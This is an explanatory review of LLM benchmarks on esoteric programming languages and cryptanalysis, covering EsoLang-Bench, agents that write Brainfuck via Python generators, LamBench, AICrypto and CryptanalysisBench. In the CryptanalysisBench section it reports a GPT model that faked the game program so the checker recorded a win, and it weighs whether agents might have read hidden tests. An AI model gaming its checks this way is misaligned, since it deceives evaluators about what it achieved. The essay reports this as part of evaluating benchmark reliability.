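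The failures differ by language. Interpreters rejected only 12–20% of the Brainfuck programs, while 55–65% ran but printed the wrong output. They rejected 88–95% of the Unlambda programs and all of the Whitespace programs. Sharma and Chopra suggest that models have seen enough Brainfuck to learn its syntax but not to reason in it, and too little Unlambda or Whitespace to learn even the syntax.

The paper's repository counts don't match the models' scores well. Whitespace has 125 tagged repositories and Befunge-98 has 86, yet models scored best in Befunge-98 and worst in Whitespace. Shakespeare has only 11, but models solved more problems in it than in Whitespace or Unlambda.

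A simpler explanation is that some languages accept almost any text as a valid program. The Brainfuck interpreter treats every character other than the eight commands as a comment, and it rejects a program only if the square brackets don't match. "Sorry, I cannot do this." is a valid Brainfuck program that reads one byte and prints it back. Nearly any grid of characters will also run in Befunge-98. A low rate of syntax errors in these two languages is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the syntax.

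Accounts also differ on the breakdown of errors. The March paper groups Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as a language with few syntax errors and many logic errors. But Sharma and Chopra's project page, also from March, attributes 93.4% of Befunge-98 errors to failures while running, such as endless loops. A user would notice an endless loop, so it isn't a silent error. For Brainfuck, both the paper and the page list most errors as logic errors, and the page puts the share at 83.9%. The evidence that failures are mostly silent is therefore good for Brainfuck but doubtful for Befunge-98.

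### Why Whitespace stays at zero

No model solved any Whitespace problem under any strategy. In March, Sharma and Chopra said that tokenisers might be removing the spaces and tabs. By May they had confirmed that current tokenisers could reproduce a correct Whitespace program byte for byte, and they rejected this explanation. The check makes the tokeniser an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out that something else between the model and the interpreter trimmed the reply.

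Even when told to output only spaces, tabs and newlines, the models wrote visible text, such as an English introduction or code-block markers. Sharma and Chopra say in one appendix that the interpreter rejects a program at the first visible character, but in another they say that Whitespace ignores visible characters, which is the usual rule. Loyola Marymount University's *Esoteric Languages* also describes spaces, tabs and newlines as the only meaningful characters in the language.

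If the interpreter ignored visible characters, as is usual, it would still read the spaces in an English introduction as commands. If it rejected visible characters, a correct program inside a code block would fail too. In both cases, the zero partly measures whether a model can reply with only invisible characters. Models can produce working Whitespace programs when they have tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports that three agents with an interpreter and a workspace solved every Whitespace problem, and that one of them had near-perfect scores in three more of the five languages.

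### Whether solved examples help

Sharma and Chopra found that adding three solved examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). In a conference abstract, they conclude that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new. In the May revision, they write more cautiously that examples "may not compensate" for missing knowledge.

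The table of results implies an even smaller gain. Across five languages, the five models solved 26 of 2,000 problems without the examples and 31 with them, a difference of 0.25 percentage points. Four of the five extra solutions came from the GPT model, which went from 2 to 7 in Befunge-98 and from 2 to 1 in Shakespeare. With so few successes, the test could easily miss a real benefit for some models in some languages.

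The comparison is also weak because the documentation in the zero-shot prompt already contains worked examples, so the experiment compares a few examples with a few more. The three added examples are also problems from the benchmark. In Whitespace, they are printing "Hello World", adding two integers and summing the numbers from 1 to N. A model could have solved these by copying, yet every model scored zero. Unless the harness left out an example when testing the same problem, the models failed to copy a working program from the prompt, which would point to trouble with producing the output rather than with reasoning.

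Examples helped much more in Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*. They had models attempt problems, checked the solutions by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy, both Python-like languages. The Pyth examples came from the same benchmark as the test problems, so close resemblance between the two may explain some of that gain.

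The two results are compatible. In Pyth and Minipy, the models could already solve a fair share of the problems and could draw on related knowledge of Python. In Whitespace, they had no successes to build on. Wang and colleagues also chose examples that resembled the problem being solved, whereas Sharma and Chopra used the same three throughout. Neither experiment shows whether a larger set of well-chosen examples would help with Brainfuck.

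### Rare or hard?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures mainly to the languages' rarity, but the languages are also hard to use. In March, a Hacker News commenter proposed separating these two possible causes by testing models on unpopular but ordinary languages such as Ada or Odin.

Sharma and Chopra cite models' successes in mathematics and point out that models also do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. But Rust is a conventional language with named variables and functions, so it differs from Brainfuck in design as well as in rarity. Sharma and Chopra also cite a study of mathematical functions in which accuracy fell gradually as problems became more deeply nested, whereas scores on EsoLang-Bench drop to zero after the Easy tier. A gradual decline on a different task doesn't rule out a steep one here, particularly because the tiers reflect difficulty in pseudocode.

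"Sum Two Integers" takes one line in Python but is not easy in Brainfuck. The tests include −50 plus −25 and 999 plus 1, but a cell in the benchmark's Brainfuck interpreter holds only values up to 255. The program has to parse text, handle minus signs, spread a number over several cells and print it digit by digit. When Sharma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent on this problem, its hand-written 1,884-byte program failed. The program that passed was 24,500 bytes long, though shorter solutions surely exist.

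Some problems in the higher tiers are much easier. One Medium problem asks for the characters at even positions in a string. If positions start at zero and the input doesn't end with a line break, the Brainfuck program `,[.,,]` solves it in six characters. It prints one character, skips the next and stops when the input runs out. No model solved this problem, even with five rounds of feedback. Difficulty can't explain that failure, which favours Sharma and Chopra's view that unfamiliarity matters. The failure is also surprising for models that solve hard mathematics problems, so the harness is worth checking.

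Sharma and Chopra also say that the documentation is sufficient, because one of them used it to write solutions to most of the problems. That author could run each attempt through an interpreter, while the models in the zero-shot and few-shot conditions could not run their programs. There is no human baseline, and the solutions show that the problems are solvable but not that a person could solve them in one attempt without an interpreter.

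### Replies that may have run out of room

Each reply could contain at most 32,000 tokens. Sharma and Chopra don't report how many replies reached the limit or whether a model's reasoning counted towards it. They therefore haven't ruled out that some models ran out of tokens before finishing a program.

The models got perfect scores in Python under the same token limit, but writing a one-line sum takes far less reasoning than planning the memory of a Brainfuck program. The error counts don't show whether the limit caused the failures either. A Brainfuck program cut off inside a loop would have an unmatched bracket and count as a syntax error, and syntax errors were fairly uncommon. But if a model used up its tokens before writing any code, the harness might receive an empty reply, which would look like a logic error because Brainfuck accepts an empty program.

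Truncation doesn't explain the visible text in Whitespace programs. It is unlikely to matter for the simplest problems but could matter a lot for the harder ones, where all the scores were zero.

### Newer models and a different odd language

There seem to be no published EsoLang-Bench scores without tools for models newer than GPT-5.4. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a rerun with new private problems for 1 November 2026. Newer models may have had more practice with such languages, even without a commercial reason for it. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026) describes a pretraining method that includes generating and running programs in a Brainfuck-like language. This is a research project and doesn't show what the large companies do.

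The closest evidence on newer models comes from LamBench, which the programmer Victor Taelin released in April 2026. It has 120 problems in Lamb, a minimal language based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything, including numbers, is a function. AI Beat (2026) calls Lamb "almost certainly underrepresented in training data", although the lambda calculus itself is a standard subject in computer science. A model gets one attempt at each problem, apparently without tools.

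Clauday's *LamBench* (2026) reports far higher scores than EsoLang-Bench. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 90% of the 120 problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 88.3%. In the May revision of EsoLang-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no problems in Unlambda, which, like LamBench's language, builds numbers out of functions. LamBench prompts include the test cases and explain how to represent the data as functions, so programs don't have to read and print text. This suggests that an odd language alone doesn't bring scores close to zero, and that awkward input and output may account for part of the low scores on EsoLang-Bench.

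The LamBench scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored exactly zero, which looks more like a formatting or setup problem than a measure of their ability. GPT-5.5 at first scored below GPT-5.4, but a Hacker News commenter reported that it moved to the top after Taelin reran it through OpenAI's API. The first run had apparently used Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

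In the initial results, every model failed at the fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing algorithm with many public implementations. One commenter attributed this to the fact that most of those implementations modify an array in place, which pure lambda calculus doesn't allow, so a model would have to work out a different version itself. Another found the prompt too terse to make clear what kind of numbers the program should transform.

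## The same languages with an interpreter and a workspace

Without tools, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting never solved more than 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems in EsoLang-Bench. In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that it solved 79 of them when it could use Python, save files and run its programs.

Interpreter access had helped much less in March, when Sharma and Chopra tested two agents. OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of the Brainfuck problems (13.8%), and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 10. Each solved 7 in Befunge-98, fewer than the 9 GPT-5.2 solved with interpreter feedback alone. Codex solved problems that process a stream of characters in one to three attempts, but it consistently failed those that read or print decimal numbers, including one that adds two integers.

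### Six agents and four languages

The June study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Three Claude models ran in Claude Code, two GPT-5.4 models in Codex, and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode, a third-party harness. In each language, an agent worked through the 80 problems in a fixed order and could not return to an earlier one. It could run programs on its own test inputs without limit, then submit up to three versions, one of which had to pass all six hidden tests. Files stayed in the workspace, so an agent could reuse code from earlier problems.

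The table shows the problems solved out of 80 in each language and the average across the four. The last column is the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
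| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The Kimi scores may belong to an older model, because the harness requested one named `kimi-k2-thinking`.

The six agents' scores span 6.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. Sharma and colleagues argue that mainstream tests hide differences in ability that unfamiliar languages expose. This is true of SWE-bench Verified, but less so of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agents' scores span 33.3 points on that test, and their ranking is nearly the same as on the esoteric languages.

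The scores on the esoteric languages may also exaggerate the differences between agents. Many Brainfuck problems need code that reads and prints decimal numbers, and an agent that gets this working once can reuse it for the rest of the session. The 80 results are therefore not independent, so the study's confidence intervals, which assume independence, are probably too narrow. Repeat runs are more reassuring, since each agent's score varied by at most two problems across its three sessions in each language.

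Rarity predicts these scores poorly. Five of the six agents scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on Brainfuck, even though it is the most common of the four languages. This is probably because Whitespace, Shakespeare and Befunge-98 each have a command that reads a whole integer, while a Brainfuck program has to assemble one from individual characters.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs, called generators, that output Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, rather than writing that code by hand. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and they did not suggest it in their prompt.

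Opus 4.6 built a Python library, `bflib.py`, that tracks the current memory cell. The example below uses the library's function names to rebuild the short program that adds two bytes. `move_to(0, 1)` adds the contents of cell 0 to cell 1 and leaves cell 0 empty.

| Python call | Current cell before | Brainfuck produced | Current cell after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read(0)` | 0 | `,` | 0 |
| `read(1)` | 0 | `>,` | 1 |
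| `move_to(0, 1)` | 1 | `<[->+<]` | 0 |
| `write(1)` | 0 | `>.` | 1 |

Together, the pieces make `,>,<[->+<]>.`. The last `>` is easy to forget when writing by hand, but the library inserts it because it has recorded that the current cell is 0. Storing the second number in cell 5 instead would require changing a 1 to a 5 in three Python calls, whereas in Brainfuck it would require recounting the arrows throughout the program.

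Opus wrote short programs by hand for the first three problems, of 102, 5 and 115 bytes. The fourth problem, E04, was to add two integers. Opus's first submission for it (1,884 bytes) failed, and its second (24,500 bytes), generated with `bflib.py`, passed.

Sharma and colleagues describe the 1,884-byte program as hand-written, but they also print a transcript in which the first submission for E04 came from a generator. That generator kept each number in a single cell, and its program passed two of the six tests. Opus blamed overflow and negative numbers, then rewrote the generator. According to the paper, the transcript is from a separate session with looser rules. But the second submission in that session was also 24,500 bytes long and also passed. Two sessions are unlikely to produce programs of the same length, so both accounts may describe the same session. If so, Opus had switched to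 generating code before its first failure, and E04 is an example of repairing a generator.

The rewritten generator gives each decimal digit its own cell and puts the sign in another. To add 999 and 1, the Brainfuck program adds the last digits to get 10, writes 0 and carries 1 to the next digit, then repeats this until it has 1000. No cell comes close to the limit of 255. The code is long and repetitive, but a Python loop can generate it.

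After generating a program, the agent runs it on inputs it chooses. If the output is wrong, the agent corrects the Python code and regenerates the Brainfuck program instead of editing it directly. Testing catches silent errors only if the agent chooses an input that reveals them and knows the right answer. For example, a program that keeps each number in one cell can add 5 and 7 correctly but fails on 999 and 1. Weaker agents often submitted after testing one example.

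The library became more useful as it grew. To find a least common multiple, Opus combined its existing code for greatest common divisors and multiplication. In the session with looser rules, where it could return to problems, it extended the library and then solved some Extra-Hard problems on a second attempt. In another run, it solved 13 of the 20 Extra-Hard Brainfuck problems, all with generators. No model without tools had solved anything above the Easy tier.

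Opus also used a generator for its Whitespace programs. Before starting the first problem, it wrote an 84-line Python program that turned readable commands such as `push` and `add` into spaces, tabs and newlines. Opus therefore no longer had to produce a reply made only of invisible characters. Sharma and colleagues' account of Opus conflicts with their project page, where they say that agents solved Whitespace without building a generator.

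### Which parts of the setup mattered

To test whether metaprogramming caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues forbade it for the two strongest agents. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 xhigh from 79 to 29. Befunge-98 scores also dropped sharply. This is good evidence that metaprogramming mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the agents also lost access to the shell, so they couldn't run other programs, such as scripts to check many inputs at once. The harness's `run` and `submit` commands were also shell commands, and the paper doesn't explain how the agents ran or submitted programs without a shell.

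The agents also solved problems with generators written in languages other than Python. When they had to use JavaScript, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77. In Rust, they solved 55 and 79. Python, JavaScript and Rust are all mainstream languages, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do if the generator's language were unfamiliar too.

The choice of harness made little difference. The same two agents solved one or two fewer problems per language in OpenCode than in Claude Code and Codex.

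Agents could run the interpreter up to 3, 5, 15 or 30 times per problem, or without limit. As the limit rose, Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near zero in both, even with unlimited runs. Using more tokens didn't explain the difference, since Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet used.

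Sharma and colleagues then asked whether weaker agents lacked the idea of metaprogramming or the ability to carry it out. In one group of runs, the agents received written advice from Opus's successful session, such as to treat Python as a compiler and store numbers digit by digit. In another group, they also received working code from the strong agents' sessions. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

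| Agent | Brainfuck: alone / advice / advice and code | Befunge-98: alone / advice / advice and code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 3 / 7 | 4 / 5 / 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 / 12 / 64 | 64 / 66 / 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 / 8 / 53 | 11 / 15 / 64 |

Advice alone barely helped, while the supplied code raised Sonnet's Brainfuck score to Opus's level. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle-ranking agents had trouble writing the code they needed, even when they knew the strategy. This is plausible for Brainfuck, but the supplied code already handled much of the task. Although it contained no complete solutions, it included routines for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, which many of the problems need. It also came from sessions on the same 80 problems, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would help with new ones.

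The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The only file supplied for that language was a small simulator for testing programs, although the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. The file had no code for generating Befunge-98, yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with it, up from 15 with advice alone. A Python simulator may have made it easier to test many inputs or trace a program step by step. If so, better testing accounts for some of the gain that the paper attributes to code for building generators.

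### Why one model scored near zero and near 100%

The tests with and without tools used the same problems but differed in many other ways. The table compares the tests of GPT-5.4 xhigh in the May revision of EsoLang-Bench with those in the June study.

| | Without tools | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Named as GPT-5.4, possibly GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
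| Form of the answer | Program written in the reply | File, which a script could write |
| Tools | None | Shell, Python and file editing |
| Test runs | None, or up to five rounds of revision | Unlimited, on the agent's own inputs |
| Feedback from scoring tests | None, or every input and expected output | Test results without inputs or expected outputs |
| Scored attempts | One, or the last revision | Up to three |
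| Memory between problems | None | Files and one continuous session |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per reply | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Documentation | Language guide with worked examples | Reference card with patterns and frequent mistakes |
| Limit on running a program | 10 seconds, and 200,000 steps in Befunge-98 | 10 million steps |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.2 | Harness default |

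Because the model without tools may have been GPT-5.2, some of the gap may come from comparing two generations of model.

The agents' advantage was that they could try any input as often as they liked and build up code from one problem to the next. Better feedback on the scoring tests can't explain the gap, because the model without tools received every test's input and expected output in the revision rounds, which the agents never did, and still solved only 5 Brainfuck problems.

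On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved at most 5 problems without tools, 29 as an agent without generators, and 79 as an agent with them. This suggests that the generators account for about two-thirds of the gap between 5 and 79, though the agent without generators also lost the shell, which probably lowered its score. The other third could come from more test runs, more room to reason, a newer model or the documentation. Sharma and colleagues did not vary either memory between problems or the documentation on its own.

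The documentation may have mattered more than it seems. The June reference card for Brainfuck warns that digits in the input arrive as character codes and calls this the most common error. The guide in the May revision has no such warning. The two sources also disagree about Shakespeare syntax. Sharma and Chopra include the line "You are 72." in a sample solution they describe as verified, but the June card gives the same line as an example of invalid code. Either the interpreters differed or one of the documents is wrong.

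Access to tools did not guarantee a high score. In June, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini had the same tools as the stronger agents but solved only 4 and 5 Brainfuck problems. In March, the Codex and Claude Code agents also had interpreters but scored only 11 and 10, whereas newer models scored 79 and 64 in the same two harnesses. The newer models are probably better at using the tools, but Sharma and colleagues didn't rerun the older models under the June rules, so changes to the test may also have contributed to the higher scores.

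### Did the agents generalise?

One reading is that the strongest agents generalised to an unfamiliar language. They had to understand what each Brainfuck command does to write a correct generator, and they had to find out why their programs failed. Nobody told them to use a generator. Human programmers do much the same when they write a compiler to avoid writing machine code by hand. GPT-5.4 xhigh also solved 29 problems and Opus 27 when they had to write Brainfuck directly, so their success didn't depend entirely on generators.

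The other reading is that the agents moved the problem into a familiar language. Once `bflib.py` worked, Opus could handle cells, digits and loops in Python and needed only a few short Brainfuck patterns. The reference card supplied several of these, including how to empty, move and copy a cell. The technique may not have been new to the models either, since hobbyists have long published compilers that produce Brainfuck. On this reading, the low scores without generators show that the models still had a weak grasp of Brainfuck itself.

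The two readings share most of the facts but differ on whether translating a problem into familiar terms counts as generalisation. The difference hardly matters to someone who needs a working program, because the program passes the tests either way, but it matters for predicting where else the approach will work. EsoLang-Bench makes the form of the answer unfamiliar while the methods stay ordinary, and it supplies an interpreter that shows what each program does. A generator can't supply the register address of an obscure chip if the agent has neither the datasheet nor the chip to test, and it doesn't provide a new mathematical method.

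Cheating could also explain the scores. The hidden tests are in a public dataset, and agents with shell access had only been told not to read private test files. Sharma and colleagues logged the agents' commands but don't report searching the logs for violations. The published traces show agents building and repairing real generators, so cheating is unlikely to explain most of the scores.

Researchers also can't tell from the data how much the agents already knew about these languages from training. Sharma and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a newly invented language. Earlier exposure to the language couldn't explain high scores on that test, but agents could still translate the problems into Python. To measure how well they work in the language itself, researchers would have to forbid generators but allow the interpreter and other testing tools.

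## Benchmarks of cryptography

Cryptography tasks mostly come in a familiar form, as Python, C code or algebra, whereas the esoteric-language tasks put ordinary problems into an unfamiliar one. The hard part of a cryptography task is finding a method that works.

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a document so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. Cryptographers define security through games between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secrets. In one such game, the attacker submits two messages of equal length, the challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to say which. An attacker can always win against the shift cipher by submitting AA and AB, because the ciphertext contains a double letter only when the challenger picked AA. A cipher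 is secure in this sense if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than a coin toss. A security proof shows that anyone who could win the game efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard.

Some earlier tests asked models to read encrypted text. McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers, and Maskey, Zhu and Naseem used a range of algorithms in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*. Such tests are of little use for assessing a model when the cipher is modern and sound, because nobody can read the text without the key.

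### Exam questions, contests and proofs

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models more broadly. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but the dated model versions run only from December 2024 to June 2025. The test has 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 challenges from hacking contests and 30 proof problems. In each contest challenge, contestants had to exploit a deliberate weakness in cryptographic code to recover a secret string. A professor wrote the proof problems for university courses and never put them online.

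| Part | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 94.1% | 97.8% (o3) |
| Contest challenges | 81.2% | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Proofs | 94.0% | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Each row uses a different definition of "expert". Three doctoral students answered the multiple-choice questions with a textbook, a simple calculator and up to 12 hours, and the best scored 94.1%. The overall human score that Wang and colleagues report implies an average of about 91.8%. The contest figure comes from the top ten participants in each contest, on the 100 challenges with usable scoreboards, and the proof figure comes from the top five scores in each exam or assignment. Choosing contestants and students by their results on these same problems inflates the human scores. The models also had an advantage, because they got three attempts at each challenge and were scored on the best of three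 runs on the proofs.

Two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, graded the proofs against a detailed rubric. On 306 answers that people had also graded, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the human scores. The models mostly agreed with people about which answers were better, but they could have reached the same correlation while being uniformly too generous. The nine-point gap between students and Gemini is therefore approximate.

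In the contest challenges, the models worked as agents that could run Python and mathematical software, with up to 100 actions per attempt. They did well on challenges based on well-known mistakes, such as encrypting one message twice with the same RSA modulus and two different exponents, which lets an eavesdropper combine the ciphertexts and read the message. They did worse on challenges about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which needed more advanced mathematics. More reasoning helped some models. For example, o4-mini solved 69 challenges at its higher reasoning setting and 51 at its lower one. Extended reasoning did not help the two Claude models, though Wang and colleagues allowed them only 4,000 tokens for it.

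Official solutions to 85 of the challenges were available online. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of those and 68% of the rest, and the other models showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination did not noticeably inflate the scores. But organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to harder challenges, which would hide any benefit from having seen the solutions.

### One wrong remainder

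One of the multiple-choice questions involves RSA, a widely taught encryption method. The receiver picks two primes, p and q, and publishes their product n along with an exponent e. A sender encrypts a message m by computing the remainder when m^e is divided by n. The receiver decrypts by raising the ciphertext to a secret exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

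In the question, p = 11, q = 17, e = 7 and the ciphertext is 44. So n = 187 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 160. The secret exponent is 23, because 7 × 23 = 161. Repeated squaring gives the powers of 44 needed for 44^23:

| Power | Calculation | Remainder after division by 187 |
|---|---|---|
| 44^2 | 44 × 44 = 1936 | 66 |
| 44^4 | 66 × 66 = 4356 | 55 |
| 44^8 | 55 × 55 = 3025 | 33 |
| 44^16 | 33 × 33 = 1089 | 154 |

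Since 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, the plaintext is the remainder of 154 × 55 × 66 × 44, which is 22. GPT-4.1 gave 65 instead of 66 in the first row and chose "None of the above", although 22 was one of the options. With no other mistakes, that error would have led to 66.

GPT-4.1 could have caught the error quickly by noticing that 44 and 187 are both multiples of 11, so the remainder must be one too, and 65 is not. It could also have encrypted each option to see which gave 44. Toy RSA problems are standard coursework, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for this mistake. The model had to do the arithmetic in text, whereas one line of Python would have returned the correct answer, 22.

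### Familiar attacks and incomplete proofs

Other failures came from applying a known attack without checking that it fitted. In one contest challenge, o4-mini-high tried an attack that works only if the secret number has few 1s in binary, but never checked whether it did. In another, a model tried the standard ways of factoring the modulus and ignored an unusual relationship between the ciphertexts. This looks like the entrenched tactics that *OMEGA* found in a small model. Wang and colleagues picked out these cases by hand and don't say how common such failures were.

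Some of the proofs contained errors in basic definitions. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random. Several models proposed constructions such as writing the short string twice, and claimed that these met the definition. A test can distinguish that output from random by comparing its two halves, which always match. In a truly random 16-bit string, the halves match with probability 1/256.

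More often, the models had the right idea but left a gap in the proof. On a problem that required a public-key encryption scheme and a proof of its security, 15 of the 17 models gave a correct scheme, but none gave a complete proof. DeepSeek-R1, for example, left out the step that extends the argument from encrypting one bit to encrypting many. Wang and colleagues note that human graders had trouble spotting such errors in written proofs.

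Published proofs also contain errors, and newer models can find some of them. The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) asked models to check security proofs from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and reports in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the models found errors in most of them. Aumasson gives no count and adds that a result can be true even if its proof is wrong. Finding one error is also easier than writing a proof without any.

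### Attacking real schemes

Contest challenges have a known solution because somebody planted the weakness. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) instead tests models on 191 schemes that cryptographers designed to be secure. Most were entries in four competitions run by NIST, the US standards institute. The schemes include ciphers, digital signatures and hash functions, which reduce any input to a short fingerprint.

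Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, all but a few of which have no known attack or only attacks too slow to run. The models tried to break most Tier 2 schemes at full strength and in three versions weakened by smaller keys or fewer rounds of scrambling. A separate challenge set contains reduced versions of seven well-studied ciphers for which theoretical attacks exist but need too much computation to run.

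Weakening a scheme by the right amount is hard. The best attack on six rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher, takes about 2^40 steps, and the best on seven rounds takes about 2^100. At a billion steps a second, the first would take 18 minutes and the second 40 trillion years. Fluri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 propose weakened versions where no standard ones existed, and its proposals sometimes introduced new flaws.

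Each agent had the scheme's source code and two hours to write a script that would win a security game unaided. It could use the internet to install software but not to look up the scheme. The challenger ran in a separate container that held the secrets. A recovered key or forged message is either right or wrong, but a guess between two messages is right half the time by luck. For games of that kind, the script had to win at least 17 of 20 rounds. The chance of doing so by guessing is

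(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 1351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13%

where the four numbers count the ways to win exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 rounds.

Automatic checks can still be fooled. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model set up a fake copy of the program that ran the games and had it report a win, which the checker accepted. The checks also cover only attacks that are practical to run. The improved attack on seven-round AES in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) would score nothing, because it still requires far too much computation to carry out.

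The table shows the percentage of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, full strength | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 22.1 |
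| GLM-5.2 | 65.3 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 14.3 |

The full-strength scores correspond to 6 to 12 of the 135 schemes. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because many of these schemes may have no practical weakness. Aumasson expects established ciphers to remain unbroken, since their designers removed the mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit and researchers have spent thousands of hours attacking them. A low score in this column is therefore weak evidence of a failing in the model.

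The comparison also left out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which were among the strongest models of the time, because their safeguards blocked the tests. Three of the benchmark's creators work at Anthropic, which gave the team access to Mythos 5, which ranked first. Automatic checking leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring, but favouritism could still affect the choice of tasks.

### Finding the weakness but not finishing the attack

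Fluri and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that in most Tier 1 failures, the model had identified the right weakness, and often the right attack, but ran out of time before it had working code. Some agents chose a harder goal than necessary. On three schemes, Opus 4.8 attempted a more difficult security game, while the other models won by forging a message.

Other agents translated the scheme into equations and gave them to a general-purpose solver, which didn't finish. Like the Brainfuck generators, this approach uses a familiar tool on an unfamiliar problem, and it sometimes works. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 broke the old cipher FEAL-4 this way, without mentioning the textbook attack that the Claude models recognised immediately. But the solver's running time can grow so quickly that the method fails on a slightly stronger scheme.

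To test the diagnosis, Fluri and colleagues gave three models the published attack along with the source code. Mythos 5 went from 42 to 44 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes and Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, which suggests that these two models rarely failed because they didn't know the attack. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 to 45. It had often attacked the wrong target, so it also had difficulty choosing an approach. The agents never opened the document describing the attack in close to half of the tasks they solved, so some of the gain may be chance variation between runs.

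The document could also make a model do worse. Sonnet 5 forged a signature for one scheme in seconds without the paper, but when given the paper, it attempted the published attack, which needs about 4,000 queries, and didn't finish. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when a wrong page of documentation led GPT-4o to replace correct calls, but here the paper was correct.

Extra time helped Mythos 5 more than the papers did. With 16 hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, including SIKE, a former NIST candidate that no model had broken in two hours. On Tier 2, 57 tasks changed from failures to successes, and in about 49 of these the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run. Another 12 changed from successes to failures, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Sixteen hours is still short by research standards, since Anthropic's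 attack on the signature scheme HAWK took about 60 hours.

### Design flaws, bugs and artefacts

A winning script may exploit a programming mistake in the designers' sample code rather than a flaw in the scheme. In a weakened version, it may exploit a flaw that the weakening created. For one hash function, the reduction cut a loop short, so the code never read the last part of the message. Two messages that differed only there would get the same fingerprint, but this is not evidence of a flaw in the original design. Each model had eight or nine wins of this kind.

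The five models together broke 14 different schemes at full strength. Fluri and colleagues attribute ten of these breaks to bugs in the sample code. Two more exploited gaps in the written specification, which let a programmer follow it faithfully and still produce an insecure implementation. The other two schemes, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in their design.

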